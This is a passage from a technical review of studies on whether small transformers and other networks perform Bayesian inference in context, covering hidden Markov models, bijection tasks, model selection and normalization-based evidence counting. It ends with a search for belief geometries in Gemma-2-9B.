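On the task with different spreads, the network was right 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.0 percent for an oracle that knew the true parameters. The network's output score (the log odds it gave to class 1) had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Λ but a linear correlation of 0.60. The score was therefore close to an increasing but nonlinear function of Λ.

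A monotonic transformation preserves the order of the points from weakest to strongest evidence for H₁, so a rule that chooses H₁ when Λ exceeds some threshold makes the same decisions if the score and the threshold are both transformed. But the transformed score no longer measures the amount of evidence. Log-likelihood ratios from independent points add up, so three points from the same unknown class with ratios of 2, 2 and −5 total −1 and favor H₀. Under the monotonic function Λ/(1 + |Λ|), the same points score 0.67, 0.67 and −0.83, and their total is positive, which favors H₁. A network that held only the transformed score could classify single points just as well, but it would have to undo the transformation before adding scores across points or computing a correct probability.

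Training on log loss rewards correct probabilities, but Chaudhry and Gadkari found that the score levels off when the evidence is strong. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, a typical point from the wider class has a Λ of about 250. A score of 10 already gives the right answer with a loss of about 0.00005 nats, so raising the score further would barely reduce the loss.

On the task with different centers, the network reached 78.3 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 percent for the oracle, and its score had an ordinary correlation of 0.86 with Λ. Most of the gap in accuracy probably comes from missing information, though Chaudhry and Gadkari take it as a sign that the network only approximates the right computation. The oracle is given μ and k, while the network has to estimate them from about 16 points per class. The true μ has length 1, and the estimate of it has an expected squared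 error of about 0.5. By a rough calculation, an ideal learner with these data would reach about 79 percent accuracy and a correlation with Λ of about 0.89, both close to the network's results.

However, the network's accuracy fell to 64.7 percent when the typical size of the shift k tripled. The best rule first subtracts the center, so the size of the shift should hardly affect it. The network had apparently learned a version of that subtraction that works only over the range of its training data.

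The evidence about the network's internals is thinner. Chaudhry and Gadkari applied the output layer to intermediate activations and found that the answer emerged earlier on the linear task than on the quadratic one. They suggest that attention heads vote directly on the linear task but compute squared lengths first on the quadratic one, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Removing all information about position left accuracy on the linear task unchanged at 78.2 percent, so the network does not need the order of the examples there, which is consistent with relying on sums over them.

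### A posterior or a point estimate

None of these results shows that a network represents its uncertainty about the task. Akyürek and colleagues recovered Xᵀy and a weight vector with their probes, but they did not probe for XᵀX, which determines the posterior covariance. If the probed sequences were noiseless, as in their main experiments, four examples in four dimensions normally determine the weights exactly, so the posterior has no spread left to recover.

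Yan and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer, because it compares steering to a mixture of tasks with steering to a single task. It shows that the network doesn't just pick the most likely task. On the Markov chains, steering to the intended mixture left a divergence of 0.062, while steering to its most probable task left 0.092. Across all three task families, steering to a single task did worst where the task probabilities were most even.

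The predictor might still represent an average task. A mixture of dice gives the same forecast for the next roll as one die with the averaged probabilities. With only three dice in a five-dimensional space, that average normally determines the three posterior weights, so the two carry the same information. The average no longer determines the weights when there are too many tasks for the number of dimensions. Suppose three coins have biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Certainty about the middle coin and an even split between the outer two both give an average bias of 0.5. After another head, the forecast stays at 0.5 in the first case and rises to 0.68 in the second. An experimenter could look for different activations in two such states, then check whether swapping them changes the later forecasts as predicted.

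For regression, a network could be trained to forecast a full distribution over the next target. The correct variance for a query x is σ² + xᵀΣx, where the second term reflects uncertainty about the weights. In the one-dimensional example, after the pair (1, 1), the variance for a query of 2 should be 0.25 + 4 × 0.20 = 1.05. A network that treated its weight estimate as exact would give 0.25. Squared-error training can't reveal this difference, because both networks would predict 1.6.

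Chaudhry and Gadkari's networks output probabilities, so their confidence in classification could show whether they average over the posterior or plug in the estimated centers. On the task with different centers, the two rules lead to almost the same decisions, but the plug-in rule is overconfident. By the same rough calculation as before, the correct log odds are only about two-thirds as large as the plug-in ones. A comparison that ignores monotonic transformations discards this difference. Comparing the network's scores with the log odds of an ideal learner that sees the same 32 points, instead of an oracle's, would show which rule the network follows.

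## Small networks compared with exact posteriors

A network that treats its estimate of a regression weight as exact can make good point predictions and still be overconfident. Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured confidence directly in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They trained small networks on tasks they called Bayesian wind tunnels, which have an exact posterior and too many possible inputs to memorize.

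In one task, linear regression, the networks assign probabilities to 41 ranges of the target. The transformer's forecasts diverged from the exact ones by 0.034 nats on average, compared with 0.22 for a feedforward network. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a single pair, ignoring the uncertainty about the weight gives a divergence of at least 0.3 nats in either direction, so the transformer probably takes much of that uncertainty into account. However, the divergence caused by ignoring it shrinks as examples accumulate, so the average could be low even if the transformer is overconfident when it has seen only a few examples.

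For their two main tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues measure a network's error as the average absolute difference between the entropy of its forecast and that of the correct one. A forecast that gives n outcomes equal probability has an entropy of log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two outcomes.

### Eliminating hypotheses

In the first task, each sequence comes from a new random bijection, a one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees each input and predicts its output before the output is shown. No input appears twice, so the only useful information is which outputs are already taken. After seven pairs, the correct forecast gives each of the other 13 outputs a probability of 1/13, which has an entropy of 3.70 bits. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections.

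There are 20! bijections, or about 2.4 × 10^18. Aggarwal and colleagues put the number used in training at 100,000, though their settings (150,000 steps with 64 new sequences each) imply 9.6 million. Either way, nearly every test bijection was new, so the network can't have stored them. But the correct forecast depends only on the set of outputs already seen, and there are only about a million such sets. Of these, 184,756 contain exactly ten outputs, so each would come up about 52 times in 9.6 million sequences. As with the coin, a new test sequence can lead to states the network saw in training, so the network could have stored a table of states.

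The network more likely uses a simple rule. Attention can collect the outputs seen so far, and the last layer can score those very low and all the others equally. The softmax then divides the probability evenly among the remaining outputs. This is explicit updating, because one rule turns any history into a compact summary, but it doesn't require listing bijections or calculating entropy.

A forecast can also have exactly the right entropy and still be wrong, for example by giving probability 1/13 to each output in the wrong set of 13. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore compared the distributions directly on this task and found a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01 nats.

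### Tracking hidden states in new processes

The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence begins with a ten-token header that contains the model's transition and emission probabilities, which are newly drawn each time. Twenty symbols follow, and after each one the network outputs a probability for every hidden state. The task tests whether a network can apply the belief update with matrices it has not seen before. Unlike on Mess3, the network is trained to output the belief itself, so finding it in the last layer would be expected.

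Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10^40 such models even at a coarse resolution. The ten rows of probabilities contain 40 free numbers, so allowing about ten values for each would give about that many models. The argument is stronger here than for bijections because the correct belief depends on these probabilities as well as on the symbols.

A nine-layer transformer had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, 0.0125 on 30 and 0.029 on 50. A feedforward network of the same size had an error of about 0.4 bits on both 20 and 50 symbols. Because the transformer's error grows smoothly past the training length, Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that it learned a recursive rule that works at any position. But a rule that used only recent symbols would also work at any position. By a rough calculation, with transition probabilities drawn this way, evidence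 about the hidden state shrinks to about two-fifths of its strength at each step, so a symbol ten steps back hardly matters.

They also trained a transformer with no attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits on 20 symbols, which is still a very close match, but 1.79 bits on 50 symbols, where the maximum entropy for five states is 2.32 bits. Both transformers nearly reproduced the exact posterior at the training length, but only one also worked on longer sequences, so agreement at the training length isn't enough to determine which rule a network has learned.

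### Three operations and four architectures

Aggarwal and colleagues divide Bayesian inference into three operations. Accumulation gathers evidence about something fixed, such as a bijection. Transport carries a belief through changes in the hidden state. Binding retrieves a stored item by its content. They test binding by showing a network 64 cue-target pairs and then asking for the target of one cue.

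The experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, feedforward networks and Mamba, a recurrent design in which each input controls what the memory keeps. The first two columns give entropy errors in bits.

| Architecture | Bijections (accumulation) | Hidden Markov models (transport) | Recall (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
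| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

They conclude that transformers can perform all three operations, Mamba the first two, LSTMs only the first, and feedforward networks none. Mamba's failure at binding is partial, since it got 97.8 percent right after 2.5 times as much training as the transformer.

The evidence for Mamba's lead on hidden Markov models is weaker than it appears in the table. The transformer's error there is 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the nine-layer transformer. The paper attributes the difference to a smaller model, but gives the sizes as 2.7 and 2.68 million parameters. If two transformers of nearly the same size can differ by a factor of 650, a factor of two between architectures is weak evidence that one is better. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) independently supports Mamba's lead. On a process with 50 hidden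 states and 100 characters, Mamba stayed accurate on contexts of more than 200 characters, while the transformer's accuracy peaked and then fell.

The LSTM did no better than the feedforward network at transport, but this may be because it failed to read a new matrix from the header and multiply its belief by it, which the task also requires. LSTMs can carry beliefs through change when the process is always the same, as Genewein and colleagues' LSTMs did on coins whose bias could change at any toss. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites Hu, Liu and Jin's work as evidence that recurrent networks may learn some hidden Markov models better than transformers do. Aggarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion about LSTMs to their own training procedure.

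The feedforward comparison is weak evidence that attention is necessary. On the bijection task as described, forecasting 1/20 for every output at every step would give an average error of about 1.1 bits. The feedforward network's error was 1.85 bits, so it did worse than a forecast that ignores the data, unless some test sequences repeated inputs. The paper's description of individual sequences implies that some did. The paper also describes the network in two ways, as receiving the whole context at once and as processing each position separately. Processing each position separately would have made success impossible.

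### Evidence from inside the networks

| Finding | Network and task | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing any one layer raises the error more than tenfold | Transformer, bijections | Ablation |
| Removing one first-layer attention head does far more damage than removing any other | Transformer, bijections | Ablation |
| Without attention in the top two layers, the network fails on longer sequences | Transformer, hidden Markov models | Retraining |
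| First-layer keys for different tokens are nearly perpendicular | Transformer, both tasks | Correlation |
| Attention narrows to the remaining candidates in later layers | Transformer, bijections | Correlation |
| Attention outputs lie along a curve ordered by posterior entropy | Transformer, bijections | Correlation |
| Final activations form five clusters, one per hidden state | Mamba, hidden Markov models | Correlation |

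The ablations show that the network depends on certain parts, but not what those parts compute. During training, each layer adapts to the output of earlier layers, so removing a layer can hurt performance whatever that layer computes.

Aggarwal and colleagues interpret the correlational findings as stages of Bayesian inference: the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses, and the last layers refine the representation of uncertainty. To examine the last stage, they plotted the attention layers' outputs. After 100,000 training steps, the points for low-entropy forecasts were bunched together. By 150,000 steps, they had spread out along a smooth curve and errors late in the sequence had fallen, but attention patterns had hardly changed.

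On bijections, however, the correct entropy before the kth output is log₂(21 − k) for every sequence. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by position, and the network has a learned vector for each position, so the plot can't show that the network represents its uncertainty.

In hidden Markov models, the entropy at a given position varies between sequences, so the effects of entropy and position can be separated. A linear fit to Mamba's final activations explained 40 percent of the variation in entropy, against 0.4 percent for the LSTM. Even 40 percent is low for a network whose outputs had nearly the right entropy. But entropy is a nonlinear function of the belief, so a network could encode the belief exactly without making its entropy linearly readable. Mamba's five clusters are also weak evidence, because the network computes its state probabilities from its final activations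 with a linear map and a softmax, so those activations have to differ according to which state is most likely.

The perpendicular keys are also less remarkable than the reported figures suggest. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052 in the bijection network, and Aggarwal and colleagues give 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. In theory, the random value should be about 0.058, which would make the reduction from random about 10 percent instead of the reported 37. Narrowing attention also doesn't have to mean that the weights are probabilities of hypotheses. Chedid points out that attention computes its weights by comparing queries with keys, and that they aren't posterior probabilities just because the computation resembles averaging over a posterior.

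### Choosing between classes of rules

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) adds a second level of uncertainty. Half of the sequences come from an arbitrary bijection and half from a more structured class, and the network has to infer which. One structured class is the rotations of 16 numbers, where each output is the input plus a fixed shift, wrapping around at 16. After one pair, the two classes are still equally likely. A second pair with the same shift has probability 1 under the rotation class and 1/15 under the bijection class, so the odds become 15 to 1 in favor of rotations. A third such pair multiplies the odds by 14.

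To find the network's implied probability w for the rotation class, Dalal and colleagues use its forecast p for the output that a rotation would give. With m outputs still unused,

$$p=w+\frac{1-w}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{p-1/m}{1-1/m}.$$

After two matching pairs, the correct w is 0.938 and the correct p is 0.942. This calculation only rescales a forecast and uses nothing from inside the network, so an accurate forecast is enough to give an accurate class posterior. It also works only where the classes disagree because, as Chedid notes, the effect of a hypothesis's weight on the forecast depends on how much the hypotheses' own forecasts differ.

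The table gives entropy errors in bits for transformers with 2.8 million parameters. Involutions are bijections that swap numbers in pairs, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3.

| Structured class | Fixed number tokens | New random labels in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Involutions | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiplication and addition | 1.11 | not reported |

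On involutions, the implied class probabilities were off by less than 0.005 on average. A shortcut could explain some of this success. The inputs follow a regular schedule of two new numbers and then one earlier output, so the correct class posterior at a given position is the same for every sequence that has not contradicted the involution class. A network could store one number per position and check for contradictions. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a random schedule would rule out positional shortcuts, and that they did not probe for the class inside the network.

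The failures are more informative, because they suggest that the networks learned to recognize particular patterns, not a procedure for comparing classes that works under any labels. For relabeled rotations, a header gave the order of the new labels, so an ideal predictor would lose nothing from the relabeling. The network learned to rule out outputs that had already been used but not to recognize rotations, and increasing its size to 316 million parameters left the error at 1.17 bits. The error was 0.009 bits when the labels were arbitrary but stayed the same in every sequence. Another network read the header perfectly when that was its only task, but was right only 18.6 percent of the time when it also had to add a shift.

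### Beliefs implied by forecasts

A single forecast often can't distinguish between posteriors, as with the coins of bias 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the whole posterior that a network's forecasts imply. They do this by letting the network continue the sequence itself.

For the coin with a uniform prior, the researchers start from 5 heads and 27 tails, where the ideal forecast for heads is 6/34, or 0.176. They sample the next toss from the network's forecast, append it to the sequence, and repeat. If the network updates correctly, a sampled head raises later forecasts, so early tosses have lasting effects and different runs settle at different frequencies of heads. Over many long runs, these frequencies should then follow the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. A network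 that kept forecasting 0.176 regardless of the sampled tosses would produce a frequency near 0.176 in every long run. The frequencies from the trained transformer closely matched the exact posterior, and those from runs started with an empty sequence closely matched the prior.

Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on lists of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had done. With eight regression tasks, the implied prior matched the list. With longer lists, the implied posterior shifted from the one based on the list toward the one based on the full task distribution. The same shift appeared when the transformers predicted colors drawn from an urn, although a direct comparison of the forecasts after 16 draws had not revealed it.

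The method's results are hard to interpret where it would be most useful. On new regression tasks, the network trained on eight tasks implied a posterior that matched neither the list nor the full distribution. The network may have had an unusual posterior, or the method may have failed. The theory requires that the order of observations eventually stop affecting the probabilities of sequences the network generates, and Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for a trained transformer.

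The method checks whether forecasts along many possible futures fit together as a single belief would require. Even when it works, it doesn't locate a belief inside the network, because a table that stored the right forecasts for every continuation of each history would imply the same posterior. Aswadi and colleagues leave open how the implied beliefs relate to the geometry that Shai and colleagues found in the residual stream.

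### Predicting a network's mistakes

Agreement with an exact predictor is stronger evidence when training did not reward it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a transformer on sequences drawn from 64 labels, each standing for a pair of values from 1 to 8. The two values followed independent Markov chains. For the test, they shuffled the labels, so the values no longer moved independently. A Bayesian who still assumes independence can never fully learn such a source. At one setting, the theory predicts a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol, relative to a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian and 2.309 for the transformer.

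Nothing in training rewarded this mistake. A predictor that treated the labels as one unstructured chain would eventually learn the shuffled source, so the transformer must have relied on the assumption that the two chains were independent. In another test, changing both chains partway through the sequence added twice as much loss as changing one, as predicted. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and symmetrically would show this doubling, so the result is evidence that the transformer separates the chains, but not evidence of Bayesian updating in particular.

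They also point out that a matching loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior, and one of their tasks shows why. Each of sixteen labels stands for a pair of values, with two possibilities for the first value and eight for the second, and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact predictor averages over 259,459,200 distinct assignments. After 1,024 symbols, its extra loss was 0.0378 bits, and an eight-layer transformer's was about 0.040 bits in each of two runs. A predictor that ignored the pair structure would have had an extra loss of 0.124 bits.

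The transformer has about 26 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 numbers, so it can't hold a separate probability for each assignment at any one position. It doesn't need to, because the exact posterior depends only on the 256 counts of how often each label has followed each other label. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention accumulates these counts and that later layers compare them to identify which labels share a value, but they did not look for either step in the activations. The transformer was further from the exact predictor after 256 symbols, by 0.022 to 0.025 bits. By then many assignments have been ruled out but more than one remains plausible, so errors in approximating the average over them are most likely to show.

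## Inferring a hidden common cause in unseen cases

Feder and Urbanke tested a 26-million-parameter transformer only through its forecasts. Mohammadpour and Franke used networks with 4,051 parameters each, few enough to trace the evidence from the input symbols to the forecast. They also left one inference out of training, so the networks could not have memorized its answer.

### One parent and two children

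The task has a parent variable, which is positive or negative with equal probability, and two child variables. Each child independently takes the parent's value with probability p and the opposite value otherwise. The network receives the three values in random order, then a delimiter, then the next group of three. Three contexts use this structure, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six symbols, one for each combination of variable and value, so the first symbol of a group reveals the context.

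Suppose p is 0.8 and the first symbol is a positive child. The parent is then positive with probability 0.8, and the other child (the sibling) with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Either variable is equally likely to come next, so the ideal forecast gives 0.40 and 0.10 to the parent's two symbols and 0.34 and 0.16 to the sibling's. The ratio of the probabilities for the parent's two symbols gives the network's implied belief about the parent, which it never outputs directly. For the ideal forecast, the log-odds are log(0.40/0.10) = 1.386.

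The children are independent once the parent is known, so their evidence adds in log-odds. Each observed child contributes +λ or −λ, where λ = log(p/(1−p)). When λ = 1.386, two positive children give log-odds of 2.773, or a probability of 0.941. Two children that disagree give log-odds of 0. In each context, the exact belief is therefore always one of five values in log-odds, namely −2λ, −λ, 0, λ or 2λ.

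In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke removed the parent symbol from the training loss and hid it from attention whenever both children came before it. The network still learned to infer the parent from one child in that context, and each child from the parent or the sibling. They trained 15 networks for each of three strengths of the held-out context, 45 in total.

Psychologists use similar tests on people. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) proposed checking whether people transfer what they have learned to new conditions. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) used such a test in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* to distinguish Bayesian inference from a learned lookup table.

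The withheld inference is a small test, though. It covers eight histories, made up of four combinations of values in two orders. The order of the children and the choice of which value to call positive shouldn't matter, so there are only two distinct answers, 2λ when the children agree and 0 when they disagree. A network that treats positive and negative alike gets the 0 by symmetry. The test of generalization therefore measures roughly one number per network, its confidence when both children agree.

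### An average that loses the count

Each network has two layers, with one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 16 numbers. Only one attention layer is useful in each network, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. That layer's attention weights depend on position and not on the symbols themselves, so it can only mix the symbols' vectors in fixed proportions.

Mohammadpour and Franke measured how much each symbol contributed to the residual stream at the second symbol of a group. A sum of one vector per symbol fit the residual stream almost perfectly, and each symbol's contribution was 0.54 to 0.57 times as large as when the symbol appeared alone. This ratio would be 1 if the network added the two contributions at full size and 0.5 if it averaged them, so the network approximately averages the two symbols.

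Each symbol's vector has a large part that identifies the variable and a smaller part for its value. The two children share a value direction, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate. When two children agree, their average along this direction is about what a single child would give, since 0.55 + 0.55 is 1.1, and when they disagree, their values cancel. The coordinate therefore takes only three values, positive, negative and zero, and doesn't distinguish one positive child from two.

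Averaging discards the number of items. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that attention without positional information or a causal mask preserves only the proportions of the symbols, so the strings 10 and 1100 get the same representation. A coin predictor with that limitation would confuse HT with HHTT. If the network also has the count, it can recover the total evidence by multiplying the average by the count.

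### How normalization supplies the count

The count comes from the part of the vector that identifies the variable. The vectors for the three variables sum to zero when measured from their mean, so the average of any two is minus one half of the third. After two symbols, this part therefore points away from the missing variable and is about half as long as it was after one symbol. Later layers can use its direction to predict what comes next. Since this part makes up most of the vector, the whole vector also gets shorter.

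The final normalization divides by a number proportional to the vector's length after the mean of its 16 numbers is subtracted. When this length is shorter, the divisor is smaller, so the same value coordinate has a larger effect on the output. In a made-up example, the value coordinate is always 1, while the variable part has length 3 after one child and 1.5 after two agreeing children. The total length falls from √10 ≈ 3.16 to √3.25 ≈ 1.80. Dividing by the total length gives a coordinate of 0.32 after one child and 0.55 after two, which is 1.75 times as large.

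Mohammadpour and Franke summarize the result as

$$\hat\Lambda_{\text{parent}}=\frac{\sigma(1)}{\sigma(n)}\,\rho\,z,$$

where z is the belief coordinate (−1, 0 or 1), n is the number of children seen, σ(n) is the divisor in the final normalization, and ρ is a readout factor for each context. The forecast is exact if ρ equals λ and the divisor halves from one child to two. For p = 0.8, the pieces then fit together like this:

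| Children seen | Belief coordinate | Scaling | Parent log-odds | Probability that the parent is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 1 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.800 |
| Two positive | 1 | 2 | 2.773 | 0.941 |
| One positive, one negative | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the trained networks, normalization causes most of the increase from one child to two, and other components cause the rest. This is more than a correlation, because normalization is a division and the increase splits exactly into these two factors.

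Mohammadpour and Franke's networks never have to count beyond two, and it is less clear how far the trick would extend. With four equally spaced variable vectors (a parent and three children), the average of two has length 0.58 and the average of three has length 0.33. The variable part alone would then scale the evidence by 1.73 and 3, while the exact factors are 2 and 3. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect trouble with much larger counts. It analyzes a single softmax attention layer with a linear readout and no feedforward layer. At a fixed width, the vector size needed to count up to L items correctly after rounding grows in proportion to L without normalization, and as L^(3/4) with a learned normalization after attention.

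Larger models also use the final normalization to adjust confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write to directions with little direct effect on the output map's result. They change the normalization divisor, which changes the model's confidence but has little effect on which word it ranks first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three such neurons in the language model GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its forecasts by more than 3 percent. Disabling them had no effect in a version fine-tuned to work without normalization. The mechanism is the same, but neither result shows that the neurons count evidence.

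### Why the withheld case falls short

In the held-out context, the networks correctly predict that the parent comes next after both children. The belief coordinate looks the same as in the other contexts, and the log-odds after one child are correct. But after two agreeing children the log-odds fall short of 2λ, because the vector's squared length drops only 67 percent as much as it does in the trained contexts.

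The 67 percent applies to the drop in squared length, not to the belief itself. In the made-up example, the squared length falls by 6.75, from 10 to 3.25. With 67 percent of that drop, it falls only to 5.48, and normalization scales the evidence by 1.35 instead of 1.75. If the other components contribute as before, the log-odds for p = 0.8 are 2.14 instead of 2.77, and the probability is 0.89 instead of 0.94.

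Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to the angles between the outputs of the network's components. The final vector is the sum of five outputs, from the embedding, two attention layers and two feedforward layers, so its length depends on the angles between them as well as their lengths. For example, two vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1 when they are 120 degrees apart, but 1.29 when they are 100 degrees apart. In the held-out context, the outputs had nearly the same lengths as in the trained contexts, but the angles between them were slightly different, and no single pair accounted for the shortfall.

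Plausibly, the general rule provides about two-thirds of the shrinkage and practice on the specific inference provides the rest. In the trained contexts, gradient descent could adjust the alignments until the doubling was right, but it had no training signal for this in the held-out context. A lookup table that filled the gap with its nearest entry might reuse the answer for one child, which is a probability of 0.80 in the example. The shrinkage that carries over should move the networks' answer beyond that value, but not all the way to the exact answer.

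People also transfer only partly in a comparable test. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) had participants guess where a coin had landed in a pond, using scattered splashes and what they had learned about the thrower's accuracy. Participants trained on two of the four pairings of thrower and splash pattern, then saw a third. Their average adjustment to the new pairing, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (fully Bayesian), was 0.59 for those who had learned about the throwers one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learned about both together. These scores can't be compared directly with the 67 percent, because they measure a change in the answer and the 67 percent measures squared length.

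Mohammadpour and Franke's method of choosing networks may make the held-out result look better than it should. They evaluated each network every 10 steps for up to 20,000 steps and kept the version whose forecasts were closest to the exact Bayesian ones, averaged over contexts. If that average included the withheld inference, they chose each network partly for doing well on it. Choosing among 2,000 versions couldn't have changed the weights to encode the answer, but it could have favored versions whose forecasts were closer to the right value because of fluctuations during training.

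Feder and Urbanke's transformers transferred almost perfectly to a different kind of unseen case, in which each sequence came from a new Markov chain with 64 symbols. The test measured forecasts made just after a symbol's first appearance, when the network had no data on what follows it. In one family of chains, the same successors tend to follow every symbol, so transitions from other symbols help predict what comes next. The transformers used this information and came within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor. In another family, the transitions share no such pattern, and the transformers correctly forecast almost uniformly. But every training sequence included first appearances, so training had rewarded this kind of inference millions of times, whereas Mohammadpour and Franke withheld the inference itself from training.

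### Moving two forecasts at once

If the belief coordinate represents a belief about the parent, changing it should also change the forecast for the sibling. Let q be the probability that the parent is positive. The sibling is then positive with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). Since tanh(Λ/2) converts log-odds Λ into twice the probability minus one, this becomes

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_{\text{sibling}}}{2}\right)=(2p-1)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_{\text{parent}}}{2}\right).$$

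With p = 0.8 and one positive child, the right side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68 for the sibling. If an experimenter then raises the coordinate by another unit, the amount one child contributes, the parent's log-odds rise to 2.773. The right side becomes 0.6 × 0.882 = 0.529, and the sibling's probability should rise to 0.765.

Mohammadpour and Franke made such changes just after the attention layer that combines the symbols. These changes pass through further layers before they reach the output, unlike the edits to the Mess3 network, which were made at its final normalization. They reused the coordinate from their earlier analysis unchanged instead of fitting a new one to the test, so an overly flexible map can't explain a match.

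The results, averaged over all 45 networks and three contexts, agreed closely with the theory. After one child, a one-unit edit shifted the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ. After two children, the shift was larger by about the factor that normalization implies. The sibling's forecast followed the tanh relation across the range of edits, most closely in the context with the strongest dependency.

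Some of these findings are more informative than others. The larger shift after two children is nearly guaranteed, because the final normalization divides an injected signal and everything else by the same number. Training also fixes the two forecasts at −1 and +1 on the coordinate. These are the states after one negative or one positive child, and the network had already learned to predict both the parent and the sibling from them. The forecasts will agree at those points as long as both outputs are well trained and depend on the same coordinate.

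The test is more demanding beyond one unit, because no training history gives stronger evidence about the parent than one child does while the sibling is still to come. Mohammadpour and Franke's simplified formulas make the log-odds of both parent and sibling proportional to the coordinate, so doubling it would raise the sibling's log-odds from 0.754 to 1.508, a probability of 0.82. Bayes' rule requires 0.765. A proportional readout would match Bayes' rule best where the dependency is weakest, but the match was best where it is strongest. The later layers therefore probably make the sibling's log-odds rise less than proportionally, as the rule requires, which would be better evidence for Bayesian inference than the formulas themselves. How much better depends on how far beyond one unit the edits went.

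### Three stored values and five exact ones

Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the mechanism implements "genuine Bayesian inference" for this task. The belief coordinate takes only three values while the exact belief takes five, but the length of the vector also reflects how many symbols have arrived. The direction of the evidence and the number of children together determine all five beliefs, just as the fraction of heads and the number of tosses are jointly sufficient for a coin. The network multiplies the two quantities only at the final normalization, so a linear probe for the parent's log-odds just after attention could give nearly the same reading for one positive child as for two.

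As on Mess3, attention combines the symbols from scratch instead of revising an earlier belief. This still counts as explicit updating because one rule covers all three contexts. Adding up the evidence from the children is exact here, which it was not on Mess3.

It is harder to call the withheld inference "genuine", because the rule has the right form but gives the wrong strength. The formula for z and n also leaves out cases in which the parent has already appeared. Once the parent is known to be positive, the log-odds for the second child should be 1.386 whatever the first child was. If only the first child has appeared, it should shift the sibling's log-odds by 0.754. A weighted sum with one common scaling can't ignore the first child in one case and use it in the other. The feedforward layers must do something more when the parent has appeared, and a table could be part of it, since training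 covered all of these histories.

The experiment also cannot show that the network represents the parent as a cause. The three variables would have the same joint distribution if the first child influenced the parent and the parent influenced the second child, with the same strengths. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit.

More children would make the test of updating much harder to pass by accident. With four children, an experimenter could train the network to forecast the parent from one or two of them and withhold every forecast from three or four. Exact updating would give 3λ when three observed children agree, 4λ when four agree, and 2λ when one of four disagrees with the rest. Averaging and rescaling would produce errors that depend on the geometry of the variable vectors, so the experimenter could calculate those errors in advance and check whether the network makes them.

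## Belief-like representations in pretrained language models

Nearly every network discussed so far learned from a process that the experimenters had defined, so they could calculate the correct belief and compare it with the activations. A language model learns from natural text, whose hidden states might include the topic, the writer's attitude or whether a passage is a quotation. No one has a full list of these states or knows their transition probabilities, so researchers can't calculate an exact posterior to compare with the activations. Instead, they have either searched a model for the shape a belief should have, without knowing what the belief is about, or put synthetic data with a known source into the model's prompt.

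### Searching for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B

A belief over a few discrete states should form a simplex. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for simplexes in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The search starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The autoencoder for layer 20 has 16,384 features, about 68 of which are active at a typical position.

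Levinson grouped features whose directions lie in nearly the same low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768. For each promising group, he added up its features' contributions at each position and fitted simplexes with two to seven corners to the results. Each fit describes every point as a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, like the probabilities in a belief state. Three or four corners fitted best in 13 groups, which became the candidates. As a check, Levinson ran the method on a small transformer trained on five processes in parallel, like the networks with factored beliefs. The method found all five parts, with a mean R² of 0.61.

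A good fit to a triangle is weak evidence that the model represents a mixture, because features that are never active together can also produce one. Suppose one feature is active on formal text, another on casual text and a third on technical text, never two at once. The points would gather at three corners and a triangle would fit them well, but the model would have no representation of text that is probably formal and possibly technical. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. In such a case, the best single feature already provides all the predictive information, so the main test is whether the mixture weights predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group does.

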